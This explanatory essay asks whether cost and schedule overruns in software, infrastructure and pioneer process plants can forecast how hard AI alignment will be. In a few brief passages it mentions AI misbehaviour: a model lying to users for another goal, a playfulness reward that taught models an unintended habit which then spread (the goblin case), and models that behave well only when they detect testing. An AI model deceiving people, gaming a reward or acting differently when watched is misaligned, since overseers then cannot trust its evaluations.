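# Can overruns in past engineering projects tell us how hard AI alignment will be?

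## What does it mean to forecast a problem's difficulty from other projects?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers intend. Nobody knows how hard it is. Some researchers expect ordinary engineering to solve it, while others expect it to need decades of basic science. One way to estimate the difficulty is to set aside the details of the problem and compare what planners of other large, novel projects promised with what happened. There is a long record of such promises for railways, power stations and software, and most of these projects cost more and took longer than planned. Before applying that record to alignment, one has to settle what "hard" means and how a forecast from past cases works.

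### Alignment, and the ways it can be hard

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that developers train a modern AI model to imitate an enormous body of human text and then reward the outputs that seem more helpful, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended. This can be trivial, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic, or serious, such as lying to a user in the service of some other goal.

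OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in enough detail to show the mechanism. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. Its researchers traced this to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage a playful style tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But the habit spread to answers given without the Nerdy instructions, where it grew by nearly the same proportion, and some of the affected answers went back into later training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause,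 and it had the same habit.

The developers rewarded playfulness, and the models learned to mention goblins. Alignment researchers worry that more capable systems could also learn something their developers didn't intend, and that it may be harder to spot and matter much more.

When two people disagree about how hard AI alignment is, one may mean the total work, which planners count in person-years (one person's full-time work for one year), and the other may mean the time it will take on the calendar. When some steps must follow others, adding people may not shorten the project. Suppose a problem needs 600 person-years. If the work divides freely, 200 people finish it in three years. If it contains three steps that must be done in order, and each takes a small group five years, it will take at least fifteen years however many people are hired. A problem may also need an insight that hiring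 can't guarantee. More staff can make more attempts, but nobody can schedule when the insight will come. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose work underlies most of what follows, gives the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of an "essentially unique" forecast, one for which little or no record of similar cases exists.

Forecasting for AI also means asking whether the solution will arrive before anyone needs it. If researchers plan on ten years and take fifteen, the delay does little harm when the systems that need alignment are twenty years away, but it could be disastrous when they are twelve years away. The answer therefore requires forecasts of both alignment progress and AI progress, and the range of each forecast matters as much as its midpoint. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people on nearly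 all cognitive tasks) work mostly from technical parameters and trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats models built on the history of other technologies as a check on that work, because the trend-based models may share errors.

### The curriculum team

*Beware the 'inside view'* recounts the standard example of such a check, which comes from a team that Kahneman assembled. In the 1970s, he persuaded Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman then asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to finish the draft. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

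One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development, and his own estimate fell within the range of the others. Kahneman asked him to recall other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch, and to think of them at the stage this team had reached. Fox said about 40% of them had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Asked how the present team compared in skill and resources, he said it was slightly below average.

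The team debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. It finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and the book was never used.

Fox had made two forecasts of the same project within minutes. His two-year figure was an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself, here the chapters written, the chapters left and the pace so far. His figure of seven to ten years was an outside view, which is based on how similar cases turned out. He had known all along how those cases turned out but had not connected them with his own project.

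The story is better as an illustration of the outside view than as evidence for it. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke, and Fox was working from memory. The more general argument for the method is that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far from it.

### Why plans run short

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate your own project even when you know that similar projects overran. Kahneman and Tversky traced it to the inside view. Part of their explanation is that a plan holds only if nothing goes wrong, and many things can. A planner who considers possible mishaps one at a time can reasonably dismiss each of them, but if a project faces ten independent mishaps, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. Adding a margin for delay seldom helps enough,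 because people adjust from the original figure and stop too close to it. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the error often appears even when planners face a penalty for underestimating, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole cause.

In a cleaner test, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students who were late in their honours theses when they would submit. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. Students who predicted longer times still tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so forecasts can rank projects well even when they are all wrong in the same direction.

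In a later experiment in the series, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the prediction they were making. This directly supports the outside view, at least for small tasks. When other people made the forecasts, they expected the work to take longer than it did, so outsiders' forecasts have errors too.

### Reference class forecasting

A reference class is a set of completed cases judged similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. Reference class forecasting corrects a plan's estimate by the distribution of outcomes in that class. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, set it out in three steps:

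1. Identify a class of past, similar projects.
2. Establish the distribution of their outcomes, from credible data on enough cases.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Statistically, the procedure moves the best guess toward the class average and widens the range around it toward the range of the class. How far to move depends on how well people can predict this kind of outcome at all. Kahneman and Tversky measured that by the correlation, ρ, between past predictions and results. With ρ at zero the forecaster's impression of the case is worthless and the class average is the best guess; with ρ at one the impression can stand as it is. In between:

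forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

In an invented example, a team plans a project at 24 months but privately expects it to take 1.1 times as long, or about 26 months. Ten similar projects took 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.7 and 4.0 times as long as planned, an average of 1.8. To estimate ρ, the team's director checks pairs of old projects and finds that she had correctly predicted which would slip more in 70% of them. Kahneman and Tversky's rough conversion doubles that proportion and subtracts one, which gives 0.4. The corrected forecast is 1.8 + 0.4 × (1.1 − 1.8) = 1.52 times the planned length, or about 36 months.

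| Basis of the forecast | Multiple of the plan | Months |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own expectation | 1.1 | 26 |
| Corrected toward the class, ρ = 0.4 | 1.52 | 36 |
| Class average alone, ρ = 0 | 1.8 | 43 |
| Limit that eight of the ten past projects met | 2.0 | 48 |

The range changes more than the midpoint does. Suppose the team was fairly sure of finishing in 24 to 30 months. In the class, the middle eight projects took from 1.0 to 2.7 times as long as planned. Kahneman and Tversky multiply the width for the class by √(1 − ρ²), which here is 0.92, to get the width of an individual forecast. The director's skill at picking the worse project therefore narrows the range by only 8%. The new range, centred on the corrected guess, runs from about 18 to 55 months. A correction this large is not excessive given the research Kahneman and Tversky reviewed. When people gave ranges that should have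 missed the truth 2% of the time, the ranges typically missed it more than 25% of the time. The formula assumes normal distributions, but Flyvbjerg found the errors in real project forecasts to be consistently non-normal, so the extremes need separate attention.

In practice Flyvbjerg relies more heavily on the reference class. His method for the UK Department for Transport used 172 completed road projects. A promoter willing to accept a 50% risk of exceeding the budget had to add 15% to the estimate. One who would accept only a 20% risk had to add 32%, so a motorway estimated at £100 million would be budgeted at £132 million. Promoters could add less only if they had evidence that their estimates were significantly better than their predecessors' had been.

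### Ratios of cost and ratios of time

The multiples in the example are overrun ratios, meaning actual cost or duration divided by the estimate. A project that meets its estimate has a ratio of 1.0, and a 45% overrun is a ratio of 1.45. Kahneman and Tversky saw that percentage overruns can be compared across technologies even when the development costs may not be comparable, because an overrun reflects how realistic the planning was, and unrealistic planning looks much the same everywhere. Learning about alignment from tunnels or software depends on overruns being comparable in this way.

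An overrun ratio measures the error in an estimate and doesn't directly measure the size of the task. An easy project that was estimated carelessly can have a ratio of 3.0, while a very hard one that was estimated accurately has a ratio near 1.0. To predict when alignment will be solved, a forecaster would need an initial estimate to multiply by the ratio, and there is no agreed plan for alignment on which to base one.

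Cost and schedule overruns need separate ratios because they can differ greatly within one project. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to cost 7 million Australian dollars and to be complete early in 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of 102 million, so the cost ratio is about 14.6 and the schedule ratio, counted from 1957, is about 2.7. The Channel Tunnel cost roughly twice its forecast, yet when Buehler and colleagues wrote, it was due to open only eleven months late. Managers can often spend more to meet a deadline or accept a delay to stay within budget. For alignment, cost ratios bear on total work and schedule ratios on elapsed time, and whether a solution comes soon enough depends on elapsed time. Multiplying a research timeline by the Opera House's cost ratio would give an estimate about five times as long as multiplying it by the schedule ratio.

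### What makes a class usable

The past cases have to be similar to the new one, but the more similar they must be, the fewer there are. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be comparable. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher forecasting a book's sales could look at books by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type, and would get a different answer from each. Flyvbjerg (2012) concedes in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. No class can be relied on to predict an outcome more extreme than any in its history. People disagree about which class suits alignment, and whether any does.

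Each case also needs an estimate recorded at a known stage. Early estimates tend to be lower than late ones, so overruns aren't comparable if some are measured from early estimates and others from late ones. The purpose of the estimate matters too. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, distinguish honest optimism from deliberate lowballing. The Opera House's published budget was deliberately low, to win approval before an election. The architect's son said it was an eighth of the real budget. If so, measuring from the real budget would reduce the ratio of final cost to estimate from over 14 to about 2. Ratios from industries where promoters compete for public money partly reflect that competition, and so would a forecast for a research problem based on them.

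A project's outcome needs to be recorded as carefully as its estimate, because a completion date means little without a record of what was completed. The Opera House, for example, opened in reduced form, and the curriculum team delivered a textbook that no school used.

Finally, choosing cases by how they ended skews the average. Lists of famous fiascos push it up, while lists of finished projects push it down because they omit the worst cases. In the thesis study, for example, the average of 55.5 days leaves out four of the 37 students, who had still not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. Fox's answer avoided this problem only because Kahneman asked about teams that had reached a certain stage. If Kahneman had asked how long it takes to write a new curriculum, Fox would have said seven to ten years and left out the 40% of teams that gave up.

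## How badly do software projects overrun, and is alignment like them?

AI systems are software, so software projects are an obvious first reference class for alignment. They also have the most data. The fullest analysis, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 information technology projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and together cost $56.5 billion. Of these, 2,739 were company projects. The researchers approached 367 firms and 29 agreed to take part, but some of those were suppliers or consultancies with many clients, so the records covered projects at 872 firms. The other 2,653 came from US federal agencies, through freedom of information requests. Many of the projects were ordinary business systems, such as software for managing supply chains, accounts or personnel.

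For 4,677 of the projects, the researchers had both an estimated and an actual cost. The estimate came from the final business case, the document an organisation uses to decide whether to go ahead. The estimate was usually the most likely cost, with a contingency of no more than 15%.

### Most projects near budget, a few far above it

The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project met its budget, but a small number of enormous overruns raised the mean to 1.8. In the worst case, a minor piece of workflow software budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

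Earlier studies had found overruns to be more common than underruns, but in this sample the two were about equally common. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023), a short correction to the original paper, reports that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects, or 40%, cost more than their estimates. It also clarifies that 495 projects, or 10.6% of the full sample, cost more than twice their estimates. The original paper's figure of 26.5% is the share of the 1,870 overrunning projects that did so.

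### The power law

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are far more common than under a normal curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that above a ratio of 2.0, software costs fit a particular kind of fat tail called a power law, in which the number of cases falls by a fixed proportion each time the outcome doubles. Their formula for the density, meaning the relative frequency of projects near a ratio x, is:

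density = 0.65 × (x / 2)^−2.3, for x above 2

Adding up the density from x to infinity gives the share of these projects that exceed x, and it reduces the size of the exponent by one:

share above x = (x / 2)^−1.3

Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the curve puts 5^−1.3, or about 12%, above ten times their estimate. Only 10.6% of all projects cost more than twice their estimate, so about 1.3% of all projects would pass ten times.

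| Actual cost exceeds the estimate by a factor of | Share of all projects on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.07% |

The real projects above tenfold were somewhat more numerous than the curve predicts, so 1.3% is probably a little low.

The exponent also determines whether the distribution has a finite variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and forecasters use it to judge how widely outcomes spread. Calculating it involves multiplying x² by the density and adding up the results over all x. With an exponent of 2.3, x² × x^−2.3 shrinks only as x^−0.3, which is too slow for the sum to settle, so the distribution has no finite variance. The mean is finite because x × x^−2.3 shrinks as x^−1.3, which is fast enough. In general, a power law has a finite variance only if its exponent is above 3, and a finite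 mean only if it is above 2.

With a tail like this, the variance calculated from a sample keeps rising as the sample grows, because larger samples include more extreme overruns. On the fitted curve, studying ten times as many projects raises the largest overrun one should expect to find about sixfold. This is a problem for Kahneman and Tversky's correction, which assumes a normal curve. For software costs, it is safer to read the percentiles directly from the record of past projects.

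Even the mean depends heavily on a few cases. On the fitted curve, the 10.6% of projects that more than double in cost average 8.7 times their estimates and contribute about 0.9 of the overall mean of 1.8. The remaining 89% average about 1.0. A smaller sample can easily miss most of that contribution. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports a mean overrun of 27% in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects, compared with 80% in the larger sample. The mix of projects differed, but a fat tail can produce a jump like that without any change in how well people manage projects.

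*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, a newer paper by the same team (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), compares 11,011 projects of 23 types, including 5,360 IT projects. The IT projects had a mean cost ratio of 1.73, and 18% of them exceeded their budgets by more than half. A larger share of tunnel projects did so (28%), but their mean ratio was lower, at 1.36. Software stands out for how far its bad projects exceed their budgets. *When IT Projects Go Wild*, Percival's summary of the team's 2025 analysis, reports an average overrun of 453% among IT projects that went more than 50% over budget.

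That analysis, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), reaches a more extreme conclusion than the 2022 study. It estimates a tail exponent of 0.92 for IT, compared with 1.3 for the 2022 study when converted to the same scale. On that scale, an exponent of 1 or less means that the mean is infinite as well as the variance. No other project type had an exponent that low. But the paper largely reanalyzes the team's own database, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. The exponent also depends on where the researchers assume the tail begins. In the 2022 study, it already fell below the threshold for a finite mean when they started the tail at any ratio between about 7 and 19. The evidence that the tail is fat is much stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent.

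### How one fault could multiply the cost

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that software costs behave this way because components depend on each other. If one part of a system changes, the parts that rely on it may have to change too, and then the parts that rely on those. They compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from a lightning strike depends less on the lightning than on how many trees stand close together.

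They tested the idea with a computer simulation. Each simulated project had 300 components that should have cost one unit each. About half the components had no links to others, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. The program picked one component at random, gave it an overrun of up to 280 units, and passed an overrun of the same size to every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly.

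A fault in an isolated component could raise a simulated project's total cost from 300 units to at most about 580, or 1.93 times the estimate. The cost could therefore more than double only if a fault spread. If the largest possible fault struck the component with 75 dependents and spread only to them, the project would cost about 72 times its estimate. Over 5,000 runs, the overruns had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data.

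The simulation matches the real data less well than the two exponents suggest. The power law began at a ratio of 2.0 in the real data but only at 28.7 in the simulation. On the fitted curve, about 0.3% of real projects exceed 28.7. The researchers took the maximum fault of 280 units from the worst overrun in their data, and assumed that faults pass on at full strength because nobody has measured how much they grow or fade. They acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects. The simulation shows that dependence between components can produce a fat tail, but something else may have produced the one in the real data.

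### Schedules slip more often, but less far

For alignment, schedules matter more than costs, because even a very expensive solution would be useful if it came in time.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedule data for 962 of their projects and data on effort (hours of work) for 158. They fitted power laws to these as well, so the same calculation as before gives how often a project that reaches twice its estimate goes on to exceed ten times its estimate.

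| Measure | Projects | Exponent | Share of doubled projects that exceed tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.3 | 12% |
| Effort | 158 | 2.6 | 8% |
| Schedule | 962 | 3.3 | 2.5% |

The schedule exponent is above 3, so the variance is finite and extreme delays are much rarer than extreme costs. Effort is the closest equivalent to the total work alignment needs, but we can't learn much about a tail from only 158 projects.

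Government projects also overrun more on time than on money. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects that lasted 35 months on average. The typical project met its budget but took 24% longer than planned.

| Public-sector IT projects | Typical cost ratio | Typical schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projects | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Projects over budget | 1.47 | 1.38 |
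| Projects more than 25% over budget (18% of all) | 2.30 | 1.41 |

The worst group of projects cost more than twice its budget, but it ran only slightly later than the other projects that overspent. This is probably because organisations can limit delays by hiring more people, dropping features, or cancelling a project long before it is decades late. If so, schedule overruns have a thin tail partly because managers won't tolerate extreme delays, and that tail would be a poor guide to a problem that nobody can shrink or abandon.

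Schedule overruns can be much worse within a single company. In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Little (2006) studied projects at Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the 106 projects took twice as long as first estimated, on average, and that the worst took nearly seven times as long. Little found that the ratios of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms were normally distributed. A lognormal distribution also has a long upper tail, but its variance is finite. One company's average can't stand for the industry's, but the gap between 1.24 and 2.0 shows how much the average overrun depends on whose projects are in the reference class.

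Little also tested the popular "cone of uncertainty", the idea that estimates become steadily more accurate as a project advances. At Landmark, the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout. Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) uses 882 successive estimates from 121 of the company's projects to explain why the cone can look real when it isn't. An estimate of the total can't sensibly be smaller than the work already done, so the final figure can be at most twice the current estimate when a project is half finished, and at most 1.25 times when it is 80% finished. This arithmetic narrows the upper edge of the cone even if managers have learned nothing. Alignment researchers don't know what fraction of the work they have done, so they don't have even this limit on their error.

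### Missing projects and disputed figures

All these ratios come from finished projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out cancelled projects because organisations rarely keep final figures for them, and they note that including them would make the record look worse. *Comparative Research on IT Project Failure Rates* (Arcidiacono, 2026) reports that 19% of IT projects are cancelled or produce something that nobody uses. If the 4,677 finished projects were what remained after 19% had failed in this way, about 5,770 would have started, and roughly 28% of those would have either failed or more than doubled in cost, compared with 10.6% of the finished projects. The missing cases matter even more for alignment, because much of the disagreement there is about the chance that an approach never works.

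The companies in the sample also volunteered, and only 8% of those approached did. Firms that keep good records and are willing to share them probably manage projects better than most. The federal data offer a partial check, because the agencies had to report their costs. The tails in the two groups had about the same shape, so volunteering doesn't seem to have created or hidden the fat tail. The mean ratio was 2.1 in the public sector and 1.4 in the private sector, which may be because the better firms volunteered or because governments run projects less well.

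A project that met its budget may not have delivered what its planners promised. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that about half of public-sector projects had recently had their budgets cut, by an average of 75%, so some apparent underruns may be projects that shrank. Cost records don't show whether the finished software met its users' needs, and the 2022 study didn't try to measure that.

Older claims about software are much more alarming, and people still repeat them. *Chaos* (1995), a report by the Standish Group, an American research firm, said that 31.1% of software projects would be cancelled and that 52.7% would cost "189% of their original estimates". Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, found that Standish had elsewhere called the same number a 189% overrun, which would mean that projects cost 2.89 times their estimates rather than 1.89 times. They recalculated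 the average from Standish's own breakdown and got an overrun of about 89%.

Even that was far above the 33% or 34% in three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992. The way Standish chose its cases may explain part of the gap. By its own account, it had asked executives to share "failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it selected projects, Standish replied that explaining this would be like giving its business away. The two researchers don't say the figure is wrong, because they can't prove it without the data, but they conclude that nobody should rely on it. They found one project report that excused a 146% overrun as better than the industry average of 189%.

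Standish's later reports gave average overruns of 142% for 1996, 69% for 1998 and 43% for 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt that an industry could improve so quickly, and suspect that the samples had become more representative. Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, told InfoQ, a news site for software developers, that the drop after 1994 had worried his team too, and that they had held back the 1996 survey while they investigated it. But he attributed the drop to changes in software development in the mid-1990s. Without the original data, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The 19% failure rate in Arcidiacono's paper also comes from Standish, so the calculation above is only an illustration.

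Surveys with published methods show less dramatic overruns. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen) found that 60–80% of projects exceed their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30–40%. This fits reasonably well with the newer data, in which most projects run somewhat late but fewer than half go over budget. Small surveys would tend to miss the rare disasters that raise the average in larger samples.

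### Is alignment like an IT project?

Alignment closely resembles a software project in some ways. The parts of an AI system depend on one another at least as much as the parts of a business system do. In the goblin episode at OpenAI, the effects of one reward spread well beyond the optional personality it was meant for. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated this kind of spread, but in ordinary software an engineer can usually look up which components call which, and nobody has a comparable list for the habits a model picks up in training.

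Requirements also change during the work. Business software gains dependencies as developers respond to new requests. Alignment researchers face a stronger version of this because the models themselves change. A method that works on one generation of models also has to work on the next, which can do things the previous one couldn't.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* reviews four common explanations for software's extreme overruns: the field is immature, its products are intangible, its goals are often vague, and the people affected resist the change. The study's data neither prove nor rule out any of them. If the first three are right, alignment's overruns should have a fat tail too. Alignment is a younger field than software engineering, its progress is harder to see, and researchers disagree about what would count as success.

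Even managers of quite ordinary projects can think their work is too unusual to compare with other projects, as some people would say of alignment. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, 2025) reports a survey in which the managers of 219 projects rated how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. More than a quarter gave a score of at least 7 out of 10. In the public-sector data, projects that their own staff called unique were three times as likely to end up far over budget. People who think their project is unique could be failing to learn from others, or some projects could really be unusual and therefore harder. Either way, believing that a project is unique is a poor reason to expect a smaller overrun.

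However, alignment differs from software projects in two large ways. First, the builders of a typical IT system know it can be built. Thousands of companies already have software that manages stock or pays staff, so the open questions are how long the next system will take and what it will cost. Nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people, and some of the methods researchers are working on may fail completely. An overrun ratio can't represent that outcome, because a project that never finishes has no final duration to divide by the estimate.

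The second difference is that a customer can check whether business software works. A company can run a new payroll system alongside the old one for a month and compare the payslips. If they match, it accepts the product and the project ends. A developer can test an AI model too, but good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested. A team could meet its deadline and wrongly declare the system aligned, and a project database would count that as a success with a ratio of 1.0.

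Despite these differences, the software record is still useful for part of alignment work. Alignment research needs test suites, monitoring tools and training code, which engineers build with familiar methods for users who can say whether they work. The schedule data are a fair guide for that part. Taking about a quarter longer than planned is normal, and taking twice as long wouldn't be surprising. The research itself may go differently. One good idea could finish it early, which seldom happens with software such as payroll systems, but it also faces causes of delay that most of the IT projects didn't. Because its methods are unproven, large projects that relied on unproven technology may be a closer match.

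## Do projects that use unproven technology overrun more?

A chemical process can work well in a laboratory and still fail in a factory, where pipes corrode and trace impurities build up as material circulates. A company building the first commercial plant to use a process knows that the chemistry works, but doesn't know everything that will go wrong at full size. Alignment researchers are in a situation more like this company's than like that of a company buying a payroll system.

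The best-known study of such plants comes from RAND, an American research institute. RAND did the work for the US Department of Energy when the government was about to subsidise plants that would make liquid fuel from sources such as coal and oil shale. Cost estimates for these plants had risen far faster than inflation for a decade. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, therefore examined 44 similar plants that private companies had already finished, using data from 34 firms in the chemical, oil, minerals and engineering industries. Most were pioneer plants, which used some technology commercially for the first time, and a few were standard plants included for comparison. Forty of the plants had usable cost estimates, 106 in all.

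### Early estimates were about half the final cost

RAND divided each plant's estimated cost by its actual cost, which is the inverse of the overrun ratio, so a figure of 0.5 means that a plant cost twice its estimate. The researchers chose this form because a few very bad estimates would otherwise have dominated the statistics, as a few very large overruns dominate the average for software projects.

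| When the company made the estimate | Estimates | Average estimate ÷ actual cost | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 7 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Before the preliminary estimate | 18 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| Preliminary estimate, after project definition | 30 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| With at least 30% of the engineering done | 27 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| With the engineering nearly done | 24 | 0.93 | 1.1 |

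Project definition is the stage at which a company works out the plant's layout, its main equipment and what a real site will require.

The inverted figures are somewhat lower than the true average overruns. If two plants have ratios of 0.25 and 0.75, their average ratio is 0.5, which inverts to 2.0. But the plants cost 4.0 and 1.33 times their estimates, an average of about 2.7.

Estimators in these industries expected their earliest estimates to be within about 40% of the final cost in either direction, and their last ones within 5%. Nearly all the errors were underestimates. The worst estimate was less than a fifth of what the plant cost, and none was more than 10% too high.

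The estimates improved greatly as projects advanced, unlike those at the software company Landmark. Most of the improvement came before construction was far along, so the companies probably learned something.

### Bad luck explained about a quarter of the error

Companies often blamed their overruns on high inflation, new regulations, strikes or bad weather, all of which were common in the 1970s. Merrow and colleagues had expected regulation to be a major cause, but reported that they had been "almost completely wrong". New rules did make plants more expensive, but estimators had mostly allowed for them.

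To separate these causes, the researchers converted every figure to 1980 dollars and replaced each company's inflation forecast with actual inflation. They subtracted the cost of strikes, storms, shortages and rules introduced after the estimate. They also adjusted nine estimates because the plants' owners had later changed the capacity or range of products. Before these corrections, the average estimate fell 27% short of the actual cost. External factors accounted for about a quarter of that shortfall. The table above shows the shortfall that remained after the corrections.

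Merrow and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to what companies didn't yet know. This tends to make estimates too low, because companies can't budget for equipment they don't yet know the plant needs. When engineers discover a problem, they usually have to add something, such as a unit to remove impurities or a costlier alloy that resists corrosion. Hypothetical sites also tend to be cheaper than real ones, and a vague plan leaves more room for hopeful assumptions.

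Some managers had told their estimators to lower an estimate without changing the plant. The researchers excluded these lowered estimates, which were usually even less accurate than the originals. Deliberate lowballing therefore explains less of the overrun in this data than in the data on public works.

### An equation for the error

The researchers then looked for facts, available when a company made its estimate, that would predict how wrong it was. Their final equation was:

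ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297 × new technology − 0.02125 × impurity problems − 0.01137 × process steps + 0.00111 × inclusiveness − 0.0401 × project definition

The ratio is again the estimated cost divided by the actual cost, so a lower ratio means a larger overrun. The last coefficient rises from 0.0401 to 0.0636 if the process is still in research and development.

| Variable | What it measures | Scale | Sample average |
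|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | Percentage of the estimated cost in technology with no previous commercial use | 0 to 100 | 28.7 |
| Impurity problems | Engineers' rating of the trouble impurities caused during development | 0 (none) to 5 (major) | 2.3 |
| Process steps | Number of linked steps in the plant | 1 upwards | 5.7 |
| Inclusiveness | Percentage of three items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks and parts, and staff costs before opening | 0 to 100 | 35.8 |
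| Project definition | How much engineering and site work the company has done | 2 (most) to 8 (least) | 3.8 |

A lower score on the project definition scale means a better-defined project. The score is the sum of two ratings from 1 to 4, one for the company's engineering and one for its knowledge of the site, including the layout, the soil, and the environmental and safety rules. A total of 2 means that the company has finished the design and studied the site properly, while a total of 8 means that it has done almost none of this.

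Each point on that scale lowers the ratio by 0.04 for a proven process and by 0.064 for one still in development. Poor planning therefore lowers the ratio more when the technology is also unsettled. Inclusiveness probably matters as a sign of careful estimating, since the three items are unlikely to cause such large errors on their own.

The equation accounts for 83% of the variance in the ratio across the sample (R² = 0.83). Its predictions were within about 0.10 of the true ratio for 88 of the 106 estimates and within 0.17 for the rest.

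The model would probably fit new plants less well. The researchers chose its variables from more than 400 pieces of information about each plant, and measured its fit on the same estimates they had used to choose them. Many plants also contributed several estimates, so there were fewer than 106 independent cases. The engineers rated their impurity problems after the plants were finished, when they knew which projects had gone badly.

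### Two plants

Suppose a company has a plant with the sample's average values and a process that is past the development stage:

1.122 − 0.085 − 0.049 − 0.065 + 0.040 − 0.152 = 0.81

The company should expect to pay 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2 times its estimate.

A second company wants to build a plant in which everything is new. The process is still in development, impurities are a major problem (5), there are six steps, the estimate covers none of the three items, and nobody has defined the project (8):

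1.122 − 0.297 − 0.106 − 0.068 + 0 − 0.509 = 0.14

This plant would cost about seven times its estimate.

The largest part of the 0.67 drop between the two ratios, 0.36, comes from poor definition and a process still in development. The higher share of new technology accounts for 0.21, and everything else for 0.10. If the first plant used only new technology and kept its other values, its ratio would be 0.60, and it would cost about 1.7 times its estimate. With only proven technology, it would cost 1.1 times its estimate. So unproven technology leads to larger overruns, but the extreme ones come from combining it with a poorly defined project.

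The second plant has the worst possible score on every scale that has a limit, and its predicted ratio is lower than any in the sample. Small errors also matter much more for this plant. Moving the first plant's ratio up or down by the equation's standard error, 0.083, gives a cost of between 1.1 and 1.4 times the estimate, but the same change gives a range of about 4 to 17 times for the second plant. If the second plant had nineteen steps instead of six, the equation would give a ratio below zero, which is impossible. The figure of seven is best read as meaning that the plant would cost several times its estimate, with the exact multiple unknown.

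### Half the plants fell short after opening

Companies usually assumed that a new plant would produce 85–95% of its design capacity. Merrow and colleagues had production records for 43 plants, and 22 of them were still below 85% in the second six months after start-up. The 43 plants averaged 72%, and nearly a quarter produced half their design capacity or less. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, against 66% for the rest.

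A second equation predicted these results even more closely than the first predicted costs, with an R² of 0.90. Each new step reduced output by nearly 10% of design capacity. Plants also did worse if they handled solids or had trouble with waste during development.

The other predictor was how much the designers knew about the plant's heat and material balances, which track what enters and leaves each step. Some designers had figures from earlier plants, while others had to calculate them from theory. For a plant with four new steps, average waste problems and no balances known from earlier plants, the equation predicts 39% of design capacity if the plant processes liquids or gases, and 21% if it processes solids. Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, later found that the main problems in solids plants were physical and mechanical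 rather than chemical.

A cost ratio doesn't account for shortfalls in output. If a plant costs twice its estimate and produces half as much as planned, each unit of output needs four times the planned investment.

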